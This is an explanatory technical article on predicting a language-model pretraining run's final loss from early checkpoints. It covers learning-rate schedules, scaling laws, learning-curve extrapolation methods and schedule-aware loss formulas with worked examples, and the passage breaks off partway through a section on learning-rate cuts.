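# Predicting a language model training run's final loss and capabilities from its early checkpoints

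## What a training run records, and why its mid-run loss is not its final loss

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers make such a model mainly through pretraining. They feed it a very large body of text and keep adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. A pretraining run can take weeks or months, so developers want to forecast it, which means predicting from its record so far how good the finished model will be.

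### The record of a run

At each training step, the training program takes a batch of text, computes how well the model predicts it, and changes the weights a little. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings for a Japanese model with 8.6 billion weights. In the first phase of its pretraining, each batch held 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. The phase lasted 3,000,000 steps, for a total of 6.3 trillion tokens. The planned length of a run is the total number of tokens the developer intends to train on, and "20% of a run" means 20% of that total.

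The main thing a training log records is the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, measured in nats. Lower is better, and zero would mean the model was certain of every correct token. LLM-jp-4 has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly over them would have a loss of ln 196,608, or about 12.2 nats. In real runs, the loss quickly falls from this level. The curve in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) drops sharply at first, then declines slowly to roughly 1.7 nats after 7.1 trillion tokens. A loss of 1.7 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.18 for the correct token. The losses of two models are comparable only if they are measured on the same text with the same tokenizer.

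Developers usually also track a validation loss, which they compute on text kept out of training. When a run never repeats a text, every batch is new to the model, so the smoothed training loss estimates nearly the same quantity. At intervals, developers also save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that step. They can test it on benchmarks, continue training from it, or use it to start a side run.

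### The learning rate and its schedule

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. A high rate lowers the loss quickly at first but makes the weights overshoot and oscillate, while a low rate is steadier but slower. Developers therefore use a high rate early in training and a low one at the end, following a learning-rate schedule that sets the rate for every step. Common schedules begin with a warmup, in which the rate rises linearly from zero to its peak over a few thousand steps (2,000 in LLM-jp-4).

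After the warmup, a cosine schedule lowers the rate along half a wave of the cosine function. The curve leaves the peak almost flat, falls most steeply at the midpoint and flattens out again at the end, usually at a tenth of the peak. With t for the current step and T for the planned number of steps, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, write the schedule in a form that, for a final rate of one tenth, comes to

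rate(t) = peak × [0.55 + 0.45 cos(πt/T)]

The learning rate is still at 91% of its peak a fifth of the way through the run, and at 55% halfway through. The formula includes the planned length, T, which therefore affects the rate at every step, including the early ones.

The alternative is a constant-then-decay schedule, which papers call WSD, for warmup-stable-decay. The learning rate climbs briefly, stays at its peak for a long stretch, and drops near the end. The length of the decay varies. It took the last 100,000 of 3,000,000 steps (about 3%) in the first phase of LLM-jp-4, and it takes the last 5 trillion of 20 trillion tokens (25%) in the schedule in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, trained a model of 210 million weights with this schedule and the previous one, and found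 that the final losses nearly matched when the decay took up 20% of the steps. Before the decay, the constant-then-decay run has a higher loss, which then falls steeply as the rate drops.

### Forecasts within a run and across runs

A forecaster is given the first x% of a run and its settings, and must predict the loss or the task score at the end of the planned run. The settings include the model size, the data, the batch size and the whole learning-rate schedule, so the forecaster knows about a decay that has not happened yet. Zhao, Li and colleagues turned this problem into a benchmark of 682 real runs, with x set at 20, in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026). For the benchmark's pretraining and fine-tuning runs, the forecaster sees ten averages of the curve, each over 2% of the run, along with the configuration, a description and parts of the code. It must predict the curve at 30%,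 40% and so on up to 100%.

A scaling law answers a different question. It takes the end points of many finished runs, mostly small ones, and predicts the end point of a larger run that nobody has started. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the best-known version, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model that they trained with its help:

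L = L₀ + A/D^a + B/N^b

Here L is the final loss, D the number of training tokens and N the number of weights. L₀ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which no model can beat because text is partly unpredictable. A/D^a is the extra loss from stopping after a limited amount of data, and B/N^b is the extra loss from the model's limited size. These terms shrink as powers of D and N, so each doubling of D or N reduces the loss by less than the one before.

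Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion weights, and fitted L₀ = 1.69, A = 410.7, a = 0.28, B = 406.4 and b = 0.34. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the printed formula fits them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponents too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. The fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives L₀ = 1.8172, A = 2085.43, a = 0.3658, B = 482.01 and b = 0.3478. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, it predicts a loss of 1.817 + 0.075 + 0.081, or about 1.97 nats. The original fit, before rounding, predicts 1.92.

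The formula describes runs that have completed their learning rate schedules, so it does not hold within a single run with the tokens seen so far in place of D. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024) points out that losses from the middle of a run, when the learning rate has only partly decayed, do not follow the formula. Luo and colleagues find the same bias.

### What a mid-run checkpoint lacks

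Halfway through a cosine run planned for 100 billion tokens, the learning rate is still at 55% of its peak and the weights have not settled. A second model, trained on a cosine schedule planned for 50 billion tokens, has finished at a tenth of the peak rate. The second model has the lower loss at that point, even though both have seen the same amount of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared cosine schedules that matched the length of training with schedules up to five times too long, and saw clear harm once the schedule overshot by more than 25%. They therefore trained each model size four times, on schedules whose lengths spanned a factor of 16, rather than reading several training lengths off one long run. The lowest loss they found at each amount of computing always came from the last 15% of a run. *Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) also found, in models with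 150 and 300 million weights, that a cosine run tuned for a long duration did substantially worse at its intermediate checkpoints than shorter runs, each tuned for its own length.

Researchers disagree more about how much the missing decay distorts a conclusion. In an earlier scaling law, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had advised developers to spend extra computing mostly on larger models, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues advised growing model and data equally. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to mid-run losses, which they said had made short training look worse than it is. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the older law and traced the disagreement to other causes: the computing cost of the last layer, the length of the warmup, and optimizer settings that should change with scale.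 It also found that careful decay is not essential for the Chinchilla law to hold.

The two positions are compatible if decay lowers every loss by about the same proportion, because leaving it out then barely changes which model size comes out best. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence for this, though it studies models that generate text by a different process from the usual token-by-token one. Decay improved the loss there by a nearly constant 2.45%, including in runs with 3 and 10 billion weights. That is reassuring for someone choosing a model size, but a forecast of the final loss still has to account for the improvement from decay.

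In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured the shortfall in task scores. They trained models for 20 and 40 billion tokens on complete schedules and compared them with checkpoints from a 160-billion-token run at the same token counts. They tested all four on multiple-choice benchmarks, then fine-tuned each on 100,000 worked examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The MATH columns below count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right.

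| Tokens seen | Model | Multiple-choice average (%) | MATH Level 1 (%) | MATH Level 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | Dedicated run | 46.43 | 17.85 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion | Checkpoint of the long run | 46.07 | 11.44 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion | Dedicated run | 49.38 | 17.96 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion | Checkpoint of the long run | 49.06 | 9.38 | 8.72 |

The checkpoints score lower than the fully trained models in every comparison, and Qi and colleagues warn against using them as substitutes. On the multiple-choice average, the deficit is only about a third of a point, while going from 20 to 40 billion tokens adds three points, so that score alone would hardly mislead a reader. The gap is much larger on MATH, where the checkpoints' scores at 40 billion tokens are almost half lower, but these models are weak at mathematics to begin with. With a single attempt per problem, the fully trained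 40-billion-token model solved 2.97% of the 437 Level 1 problems and the checkpoint solved 1.37%, or 13 problems against 6. The models were also fine-tuned before this test, so it measures the checkpoints less directly. The checkpoints do seem to be worse, but the size of the gap in mathematics is much less certain.

A run's current loss differs from its final loss because the model has more tokens to train on and the learning rate has yet to finish decaying. A rough calculation suggests that both matter. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, the loss of a model with 70 billion weights falls by about 0.06 nats when its training grows from 280 billion tokens to 1.4 trillion, or from 20% to 100% of Chinchilla's length. If the learning-rate decay lowers a loss near 2 nats by 2.45%, that would take off about another 0.05. The percentage comes from another kind of model and may not carry over, but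 if it does, the two effects are about the same size. Several later methods mainly aim to account for the decay, either by adding a term for it to the formula or by running a short decay from the checkpoint and measuring the result.

With a constant-then-decay schedule, all of that second part comes late. Liu and colleagues saw benchmark scores climb slowly for trillions of tokens and then rise sharply once the decay began. With a cosine schedule, the loss is still falling near the end, but Hägele and colleagues caution that much of this fall comes from the shrinking learning rate, which by then is generally too low for much further progress. Extrapolating the curve past the end of the schedule can therefore overestimate how much more training would help.

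### The forecast to beat, and who needs one

The simplest forecast, the last-value forecast, takes the most recent observed loss and repeats it for the rest of the run. On a falling loss curve it is too high, by around 0.11 nats in the Chinchilla example. A useful method must do better, so its error in nats means little without the last-value forecast's error for comparison. An average error of 0.03 nats is good if the last-value forecast is off by 0.11, but worthless if that forecast is also off by 0.03, as it may be late in a run.

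Zhao and colleagues build this comparison into their measure. For each run, they divide the forecaster's mean absolute error by that of the last-value forecast. They then take the geometric mean of these ratios over all runs and subtract it from one to get the forecaster's skill. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the last-value forecast, and a negative skill is worse than it. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, where a model trains on scores for its own answers, most methods barely improve on the last-value forecast.

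Most people who want such forecasts are deciding where to spend computing. A researcher comparing settings, or an AI agent running experiments on its own, can start n runs, watch each for 20% of its length and finish only the m most promising. This uses 0.2 + 0.8 × m/n of the computing needed to finish them all, so finishing one run out of eight uses 30%. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten groups of pretraining runs this way, continuing only the run in each group that a language model forecast would end best. This took about two thirds less computing than full training, and the gap between the chosen run's final loss and the best in its group was, on average, no more than 1% of the group's range. A developer with one very large run must decide instead whether to stop it, extend it or begin the decay now.

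Mid-run losses can be unreliable even for choosing between runs, which requires only their order, because that order can change later in training. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of model architectures, pretraining runs changed rank during learning-rate decay, so the study compares only the final checkpoints of complete schedules.

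## Extending the loss curve by itself

The simplest forecasting methods only extend the observed curve. They come from hyperparameter search, in which a program tries many combinations of the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers, and keeps the best one. Most combinations are poor, so a search wastes most of its computing unless it stops the poor runs early. Researchers built most of these methods for small networks, and many of the early ones predate large language models.

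### Stopping poor runs

Experts who tune a network by hand often see early that a run is going badly and stop it. Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015) automated this for image-recognition networks in *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*. They forecast validation accuracy, the share of held-out images that a network labels correctly, so their curves rise to a plateau instead of falling to one as loss curves do.

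They took 11 families of curves from the literature, including power laws, exponentials and S-shaped curves, and found that no single family described every run. In an earlier workshop paper, Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2014) had tried Bayesian model averaging, which weights each family by its probability given the data. It often settled, with too much confidence, on one imperfect family. They therefore added the families together:

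accuracy(t) = w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t) + … + w₁₁f₁₁(t) + noise

Each family f has its own parameters, and every weight w must be positive. Many different values of the weights and parameters fit the beginning of a curve about equally well, so the method collects a large sample of them instead of picking the best fit. It does this with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the possible values that spends more time where the fit is more probable. Each sampled set of values gives a complete curve, and the final accuracies of these curves together give a probability distribution over the run's final accuracy. The method excludes curves that end lower than they began.

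Every 30 epochs (passes through the training data), the stopping rule computes the probability that the current run's final accuracy will match or beat that of the best network found so far. If that probability is below 5%, the program stops the run and gives the search the expected final accuracy in place of the real one.

On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the rule cut the average time to search 100 networks from 40 hours to 18. A search over 100 larger networks took about 8 days on four GPUs, and Domhan and colleagues estimated that it would have taken more than 20 days without the rule. The best network from that search mislabeled 8.81% of the test images, compared with 9.08% for the best comparable network previously published.

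These savings do not require an accurate forecast. If the best network so far has reached 80% accuracy, the search can safely discard a run forecast to reach 60%, even if that forecast is off by ten points. A developer who wants to predict a language model's final loss to within a few hundredths of a nat needs a much more accurate forecast from the same kind of curve.

### Pausing runs and resuming them

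If a search permanently stops a run because of a mistaken forecast, it cannot correct the mistake. *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Swersky, Snoek and Adams, 2014) describes a search that can pause ("freeze") a run, train others, and resume ("thaw") the first if it looks promising again. The search uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a probabilistic model of how results depend on settings and uses it to choose what to train next.

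Their model assumes that the loss decays roughly exponentially towards an unknown final value. It is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves, and its main ingredient is a kernel, a function that gives how strongly the values at two times t and t′ vary together. No single decay rate λ suits every run, so the kernel averages over all of them, with weights ψ(λ) from a gamma distribution:

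k(t, t′) = ∫ e^(−λt) e^(−λt′) ψ(λ) dλ = β^α / (t + t′ + β)^α

The kernel describes how the loss differs from its final value. It shrinks as t and t′ grow, and the fitted constants α and β control how fast. A second Gaussian process links the final values of different runs, so that runs with similar settings have similar predicted final values.

At each turn, the program lists the ten paused runs and three untried settings that seem most likely to reach a low final loss. For each one, it simulates a few possible results of one more epoch and calculates how much those results would reduce the uncertainty about which setting is best. It then trains the candidate with the largest expected reduction.

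Swersky and colleagues tested the method on a simple digit classifier, a topic model of 250,000 Wikipedia articles and a model of 100,000 film ratings. In all three, it reached a low loss in fewer epochs than the best standard Bayesian optimization method. None of these was a deep network, and Domhan and colleagues reported that the method did not yet work well on deep networks, possibly because it allows only one kind of curve. *Bayesian Optimization for Iterative Learning* (2019) describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a good run's reward can drop sharply by chance. An exponential model then predicts a poor final reward, and the search abandons a good setting.

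### Networks trained on artificial curves

MCMC is slow because it must be rerun for every new curve and every point added to a curve. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues, 2023) replaces those repeated runs with a single training phase. Its model, LC-PFN, is a prior-data fitted network, which is a transformer trained only on artificial examples, in this case learning curves, to make probabilistic forecasts.

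They generated 10 million artificial curves by drawing random weights and parameters for three of the 11 families and adding a little noise. They kept only curves that stayed between 0 and 1 and ended higher than they started, so real loss curves are flipped and rescaled to match. During training, the network receives each curve up to a random cut and learns to give high probability to the values after it. Once trained, it forecasts a new curve in one pass, with no fitting. The largest version has 26 million weights and took about eight hours to train. On artificial curves cut at 10% of their length, a smaller version took 0.006 seconds per forecast, compared with 103 seconds for the best MCMC setting, and gave slightly more probability to the true continuation.

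Adriaensen and colleagues tested LC-PFN on 20,000 real curves from four public collections. On 45 of 53 tasks, searches that used LC-PFN with the 5% stopping rule were two to six times faster than searches without stopping. The rule failed on the three tasks from NAS-Bench-201, a collection of image networks. They attribute this to a bend partway through those curves that none of the artificial curves had. The loss curve of a constant-then-decay run also bends when the decay begins.

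Rakotoarison, Adriaensen and colleagues (2024) built FT-PFN, a version for freeze-thaw search, in *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*. It takes the partial curves of many runs at once, together with their hyperparameters. They made artificial data of this kind by using a randomly initialized network to turn hyperparameters into curve parameters, so that similar settings produce similar curves. Some of these artificial curves stall or diverge at a random point.

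Relying on a single formula can make forecasts overconfident. On Taskset, one of the collections, an earlier method that combines five power-law fits had the same median squared error as FT-PFN, 0.004 with 1,000 observed values. But its forecasts were much too confident. Its average log-likelihood, which measures how much probability a forecaster gave to what really happened, was −20.4, against 3.0 for FT-PFN. On PD1, a collection that includes transformers, hyperparameters added little to FT-PFN, which had a log-likelihood of 1.13 with them and 1.12 without them.

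FT-PFN matched or beat the earlier freeze-thaw methods in searches that used about as much training as 20 full runs. A developer with only enough compute for one very large run couldn't do such a search, and Rakotoarison and colleagues wrote that reaching the efficiency needed for language-model pretraining "remains a challenging endeavor".

### Keeping the current leaders

Many searches make no forecasts. Adriaensen and colleagues noted in 2023 that leading search programs still relied on successive halving, which trains all candidates briefly, drops the worst, trains the rest for longer and repeats. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example with 81 candidates and a reduction factor of 3. All 81 train for one unit of time, the best 27 for three units, the best 9 for nine, the best 3 for 27, and the best one for 81. Each round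 takes 81 units in total, so the search takes 405, compared with 6,561 for training every candidate to the end.

The first cut in this example comes after 1/81 of a full run, and the method works only if the order of the runs at that point resembles their final order. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) shows that, for a search to be certain of the order of two runs that will end at losses v₁ and v₂, each run must be within (v₂ − v₁)/2 of its final loss. Runs that end 0.02 nats apart must each be within 0.01 nats of their final loss, which happens very late in training. This is a worst case, however, because two curves that fall in parallel have the same order throughout.

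Nobody knows in advance how early the candidates' ranking will settle, so Hyperband repeats successive halving with a different amount of training before the first cut. In the same example, it starts 81 candidates at one unit each, then 34 new ones at three units, 15 at nine and 8 at 27, and trains the last 5 in full. Like successive halving, it cannot resume a run it has dropped. Li and colleagues found it 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian optimization methods on a range of problems.

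Runs change rank when something that affects the final result takes effect late in training. In a sweep by Zhao and colleagues, a code change took effect only after the first 20% of each run. Predicting that the run currently ahead in each pair would finish ahead was right for 46% of pairs, no better than chance.

The learning rate also causes crossings, and it does so in a predictable direction. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied a simple model of training with the expected loss

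L = ½ Σ hᵢ(θᵢ² + σᵢ²)

Here θᵢ is the distance from the best value in direction i, hᵢ is the steepness of the loss in that direction, and σᵢ² is the noise from training on random batches. With a high learning rate, the weights keep bouncing in the steep directions, which keeps the loss high, but they make good progress in the shallow ones. Lowering the rate reduces the bouncing and cuts the loss at once, but makes later progress slow. A search that compares runs after a short time therefore selects learning rates that are too low.

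In a version with 1,000 directions, always choosing the learning rate that gave the lowest loss at the next step led to a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps. A schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 reached 4.25. It kept the rate high for about 50 steps, with little visible gain in the steep directions, and then lowered it. The bias requires both noise and directions of very different steepness, and neural network training usually has both. When either was missing, the step-by-step choice was best.

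Wu and colleagues found the same bias in a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits. At step 20,000, the training loss was more than a thousand times higher with a schedule tuned for the loss after 100 steps than with one tuned for all 20,000. A hundred steps is 0.5% of that run, so a search based on the first fifth of each run should be less biased, though it would still tend to favor runs with low learning rates.

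### Two fits to the same beginning

Even when a run's curve follows a known formula exactly, its beginning may not determine its end. Suppose a run will train on 100 billion tokens, and the log gives the average loss at 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 billion tokens with random errors of about 0.01 nats. A forecaster fits

L(t) = L₀ + A t^(−a)

with t in billions of tokens. Here are two sets of parameters:

| Tokens (billions) | Loss with L₀ = 1.80, A = 1.60, a = 0.30 | Loss with L₀ = 2.01, A = 1.48, a = 0.40 |
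|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.856 | 2.860 |
| 8 | 2.657 | 2.654 |
| 12 | 2.559 | 2.558 |
| 16 | 2.496 | 2.498 |
| 20 | 2.451 | 2.457 |
| 50 | 2.295 | 2.320 |
| 100 | 2.202 | 2.245 |

The curves are never more than 0.006 nats apart at the five observed points, so errors of 0.01 nats hide the difference, but they are 0.043 nats apart at the end. A curve that slowly approaches a low floor L₀ looks at first like one that approaches a higher floor faster. The exponents are also plausible, since the data exponents in the original and refitted Chinchilla laws, 0.28 and 0.37, differ by about as much.

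Both fits are far better than the last-value forecast, which would stay near 2.45 and miss by more than 0.2 nats whichever curve is right. But the 0.043-nat gap between them is large at this stage of a run. The first curve reaches 2.245 at about 71 billion tokens, so the gap is as large as the improvement it predicts from the last 29 billion. Errors of 0.002 nats would be small enough to distinguish these two curves, but not two with closer exponents. Sampling many fits, as Domhan and colleagues did, at least shows how much the forecasts vary, which a single best fit hides.

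The table can also be read as two separate runs. The second is slightly ahead at 8 and 12 billion tokens but finishes clearly behind, so a search that dropped the trailing run at either point would lose the better one, even with no noise.

### Loss by token position

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models*, applied curve fitting to language-model pretraining by fitting the early part of the target run, without using smaller runs. They first tried a single power law on complete loss curves from models with 9.8 and 58 million weights. It explained only 63% and 76% of the variation in the loss, so they split the loss by each token's position in its sequence.

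Tokens late in a sequence have more text before them and are easier to predict. At any moment in training, the loss at position i closely follows

Lᵢ = a₀/(1 + a₁i) + a₂

where a₂ is the level that the loss approaches far into the sequence, a₀ sets how much worse the first tokens are, and a₁ sets how quickly that disadvantage fades. Xiong and colleagues then fit a separate formula to the way each of the three numbers changes over training. After an early phase, a₀ and a₁ barely move, and the method holds them fixed. From then on, all further improvement comes from a₂, equally at every position. Averaging Lᵢ over the positions gives the forecast of the overall loss. On the two small models, the full formula explained about 99% of the variation.

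To test forecasting, they trained models with 468 million, 1.2 billion and 6.7 billion weights on 400 billion tokens each, and fitted the formula to the first 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the run. The mean squared error over the rest of the run was always below 0.01, but this only guarantees a typical error below 0.1 nats, which would not be much use late in a run. A comparison with a plain power law on the 1.2-billion-weight model is more informative. When fitted to the first 10% of training, the formula had an R² of 0.87 and the power law had an R² of −1.26, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than a flat line at the average of the later losses.

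Xiong and colleagues also used the method to choose a mixture of training data. They trained five candidate mixtures for 10 billion tokens, 2.5% of the full run, and picked the one with the lowest forecast final loss. Another mixture was ahead at that point, but after full training the chosen one had a lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) at both model sizes they tried, 8.58 against 8.65 and 7.50 against 7.55. Both gaps are less than 0.01 nats of loss. The forecasts may have ranked the mixtures correctly because their errors were similar for all five, but two comparisons are too few to show that the method does this reliably.

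The method also uses the learning rate schedule. Every run in the study followed a cosine schedule, and Xiong and colleagues noticed that a₂ also falls along a cosine in the later part of training. Their forecast therefore includes a cosine of the same length as the planned run. When the observed part ends before this later phase, the program calculates how much further a₂ will fall by joining the cosine smoothly to the earlier curve. Because the late shape comes from the schedule, a run that held its learning rate constant until near the end would need a different formula.

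### A decay that has not begun

Forecasters that receive only the curve lack this information. They can still do well when most of the remaining improvement comes from further data. For example, LC-PFN reaches a skill of 0.62 on the smooth loss curves in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues. But the first fifth of a cosine run contains little of the effect of learning-rate decay, and the first fifth of a constant-then-decay run contains none. Adding artificial curves with late drops to LC-PFN's training would teach the network how common such drops are, but it could not determine whether a particular run will have one.

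Suppose two 100-billion-token runs are identical, including the order of the data, and use the same constant learning rate for the first 80 billion tokens. One run then decays the rate to zero, while the other keeps it constant. If the constant-rate run follows the first curve in the table, its final loss is 2.20 nats. If decay lowers the loss by 2.45%, as in the study of diffusion language models, the other run ends near 2.15. At 20 billion tokens the two loss curves are identical, so a method that uses only the curve must make the same forecast for both runs, and it will miss at least one final loss by 0.027 nats or more. Logging the loss more often cannot reduce that error, because the runs differ only in their schedules until the decay begins.

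## Formulas that include the learning-rate schedule

A forecaster can tell those two runs apart only by using the schedule. Tissue and colleagues proposed a formula that includes the schedule and has four fitted parameters. Luo and colleagues proposed a more detailed one with seven. Both formulas predict the loss at every step of a run, not only at the end.

### A term for progress and a term for decay

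The formula by Tissue and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues call the Momentum Law, gives the loss at step s as

L(s) = L₀ + A × S₁^(−a) − C × S₂

S₁ measures how far training has progressed, and S₂ measures how much the learning rate has fallen. L₀ is the level that the loss would approach at a constant learning rate. The forecaster fits L₀ and the positive constants A, a and C to the loss curves of existing runs. The formula comes from observed curves rather than theory, and *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) calls it a heuristic rule.

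Tissue and colleagues began with a constant learning rate. Under this schedule, every step can be treated as the end of a run, so they expected the whole loss curve to follow the power law that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to the final losses of finished runs. When the learning rate changed, the loss curve took on a shape similar to the rate's own curve, falling faster while the rate fell and rising if the rate rose again. They first guessed that they could account for this by subtracting an amount proportional to the fall in the rate from the power law's prediction.

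That guess ignores how little the weights move late in a decay. A training step moves them by roughly the learning rate times the length of the gradient, the vector that gives the slope of the loss in every direction, and the gradient shrinks too as the rate falls. Tissue and colleagues therefore replaced the number of steps with the summed learning rate, where ηᵢ is the rate at step i:

S₁ = η₁ + η₂ + … + η_s

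Ten steps at a tenth of the peak rate add as much to S₁ as one step at the peak.

The guess also had the timing wrong. In one experiment, they lowered the rate in a straight line over 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 steps and then raised it again over 5,000. The loss kept falling for a while after the rate had turned upwards, and the lag was longer when the fall had been steeper. A shorter lag appeared when they raised the rate first and then lowered it. They compared this to a ball that keeps rolling after it reaches the bottom of a slope, and gave the decay term a memory:

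mᵢ = λmᵢ₋₁ + (ηᵢ₋₁ − ηᵢ)

S₂ = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_s

The memory factor λ is slightly below 1, and they used 0.999. If the rate drops by δ, m jumps by δ and then loses a thousandth of its value at every step. S₂ adds up these fading values, so over n steps a single drop contributes

δ × (1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ)

With λ = 0.999, this approaches 1,000δ, reaching 63% of that level after 1,000 steps and 98% after 4,000. A rise in the learning rate counts as a negative drop, so it raises the predicted loss.

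Nobody has fully explained the lag. Tissue and colleagues tested whether it comes from AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, which keeps running averages of past gradients. Lengthening one of those averages barely changed the loss curves. Some of the lag comes from S₁, which keeps growing, and so keeps lowering the loss, while the learning rate rises. But when the rate rises first and then falls, S₁ should shorten the lag, and they still saw a lag in that case.

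### A worked example

In their main experiments, Tissue and colleagues trained a model with 594 million weights, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors. Each batch held 4 million tokens, and the peak rate was 0.0002. They trained it for 20,000 steps (80 billion tokens) at a constant rate, and again on a cosine schedule that ended at zero. A single set of numbers fitted both curves:

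L(s) = 2.628 + 0.429 × S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 × S₂

At a constant rate, S₁ is 20,000 × 0.0002 = 4 and S₂ is zero. (This counts the warmup at the peak rate, as they did.) The final loss is 2.628 + 0.429 × 4^(−0.550) = 2.628 + 0.200, or about 2.83 nats.

Now suppose the rate falls linearly to zero over the last 4,000 steps. The average rate during the decay is half the peak, so S₁ is 3.6, and the progress term is 0.212 instead of 0.200. Each decay step lowers the rate by 0.0002/4,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁸. Summing the contributions of all 4,000 drops gives S₂ = 0.151, which lowers the loss by 0.411 × 0.151 = 0.062. The final loss is 2.628 + 0.212 − 0.062, or about 2.78 nats, which is 0.05 lower than without the decay.

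The same calculation for three schedules and two lengths gives:

| Steps | Schedule | S₁ | Progress term | Decay term | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Constant | 4.0 | 0.200 | 0 | 2.828 |
| 20,000 | Linear decay over the last 4,000 steps | 3.6 | 0.212 | 0.062 | 2.778 |
| 20,000 | Cosine to zero | 2.0 | 0.293 | 0.081 | 2.840 |
| 60,000 | Constant | 12.0 | 0.109 | 0 | 2.737 |
| 60,000 | Linear decay over the last 12,000 steps | 10.8 | 0.116 | 0.075 | 2.669 |
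| 60,000 | Cosine to zero | 6.0 | 0.160 | 0.082 | 2.706 |

The cosine run ends slightly behind the constant one at 20,000 steps, as Tissue and colleagues also saw in their real runs, but well ahead of it at 60,000. Decaying from this peak rate to zero can lower the loss by at most 0.411 × 0.2 = 0.082 nats, whatever the length of the run. But the cosine schedule's lower rates also slow progress, which adds 0.093 nats to the loss in the short run and 0.051 in the long one.

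### Forecasting longer runs

Tissue and colleagues then used the same four numbers to forecast 60,000-step runs on schedules they had not fitted. The mean error was about 0.2%, or 0.005 nats. In the 60,000-step example with linear decay, a forecast that left out the decay would be off by 0.069 nats. One test schedule raised the learning rate again several times, although neither fitted run contained such a rise. The two fitted runs totaled 40,000 steps, two thirds the length of one target run.

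They found the same average error with a model of 293 million weights, where they fitted runs of 30,000 steps and forecast runs of 120,000. The error was also the same for a small mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Their longest forecast was for a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used one run with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule, each 30,000 steps long, to predict the late drop in loss of a 350,000-step constant-then-decay run, and the real curve followed the forecast closely. They also fitted the published loss curves of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, but fitting a finished curve is much easier than forecasting one.

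The formula also predicted a result that contradicted earlier work. Hägele and colleagues had found that a decay that drops quickly at first and then levels off works better than a cosine-shaped decay, regardless of what fraction of the run is spent decaying. The fitted formula predicted the same for a decay over the last 10% of a run, but predicted that the cosine shape would work better over the last 50%. Tissue and colleagues trained models for 50,000 steps to check, and the results matched both predictions.

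But the formula fails when the rate reaches zero and stays there. Suppose a run keeps the peak rate for 55,000 steps and then spends 5,000 steps at zero. The weights stop moving, so the loss stays at 2.743 nats, by the fitted formula. Yet S₂ keeps growing, because the memory of the rate drop adds to it at every step even when the rate is zero. The formula therefore predicts a final loss of 2.661, lower than any value in the table. Tissue and colleagues knew of this flaw and tried multiplying each step's contribution by a power of the current rate. The fitted power was close to zero, which left the formula almost unchanged, so they kept the original.

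### One cut in the rate

Luo and colleagues built their formula from simpler experiments. In one, they trained a model at a learning rate of 0.0003 for 8,000 steps and then cut the rate to 0.00009 in a single step. They compared this run with another that stayed at 0.0003 to isolate the effect of the cut.

They matched the two runs by summed learning rate instead of by step. When steps are small, training approximates a smooth descent in which each step moves time forward by the learning rate, so two runs with the same sum have descended for the same time. In the 3,000 steps after the cut, the sum grows by 3,000 × 0.00009 = 0.27. The constant run's sum grows that much in 900 steps, so they compared its loss at step 8,900 with the other run's loss at step 11,000 to measure the extra drop that the lower rate produced.

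The extra drop starts at zero, grows quickly and levels off at around 0.09 nats. The Momentum Law implies that it approaches its final level exponentially. When Luo and colleagues fitted an exponential to the measurements, they got 0.079 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) for the drop x steps after the cut. By step 500 this curve is 99% complete, and it adds only 0.0005 nats over the next 2,500 steps. The measured drop kept growing slowly, and a power law followed it better:

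0.13 × [1 − (1 + 0.21x)^(−0.15)]

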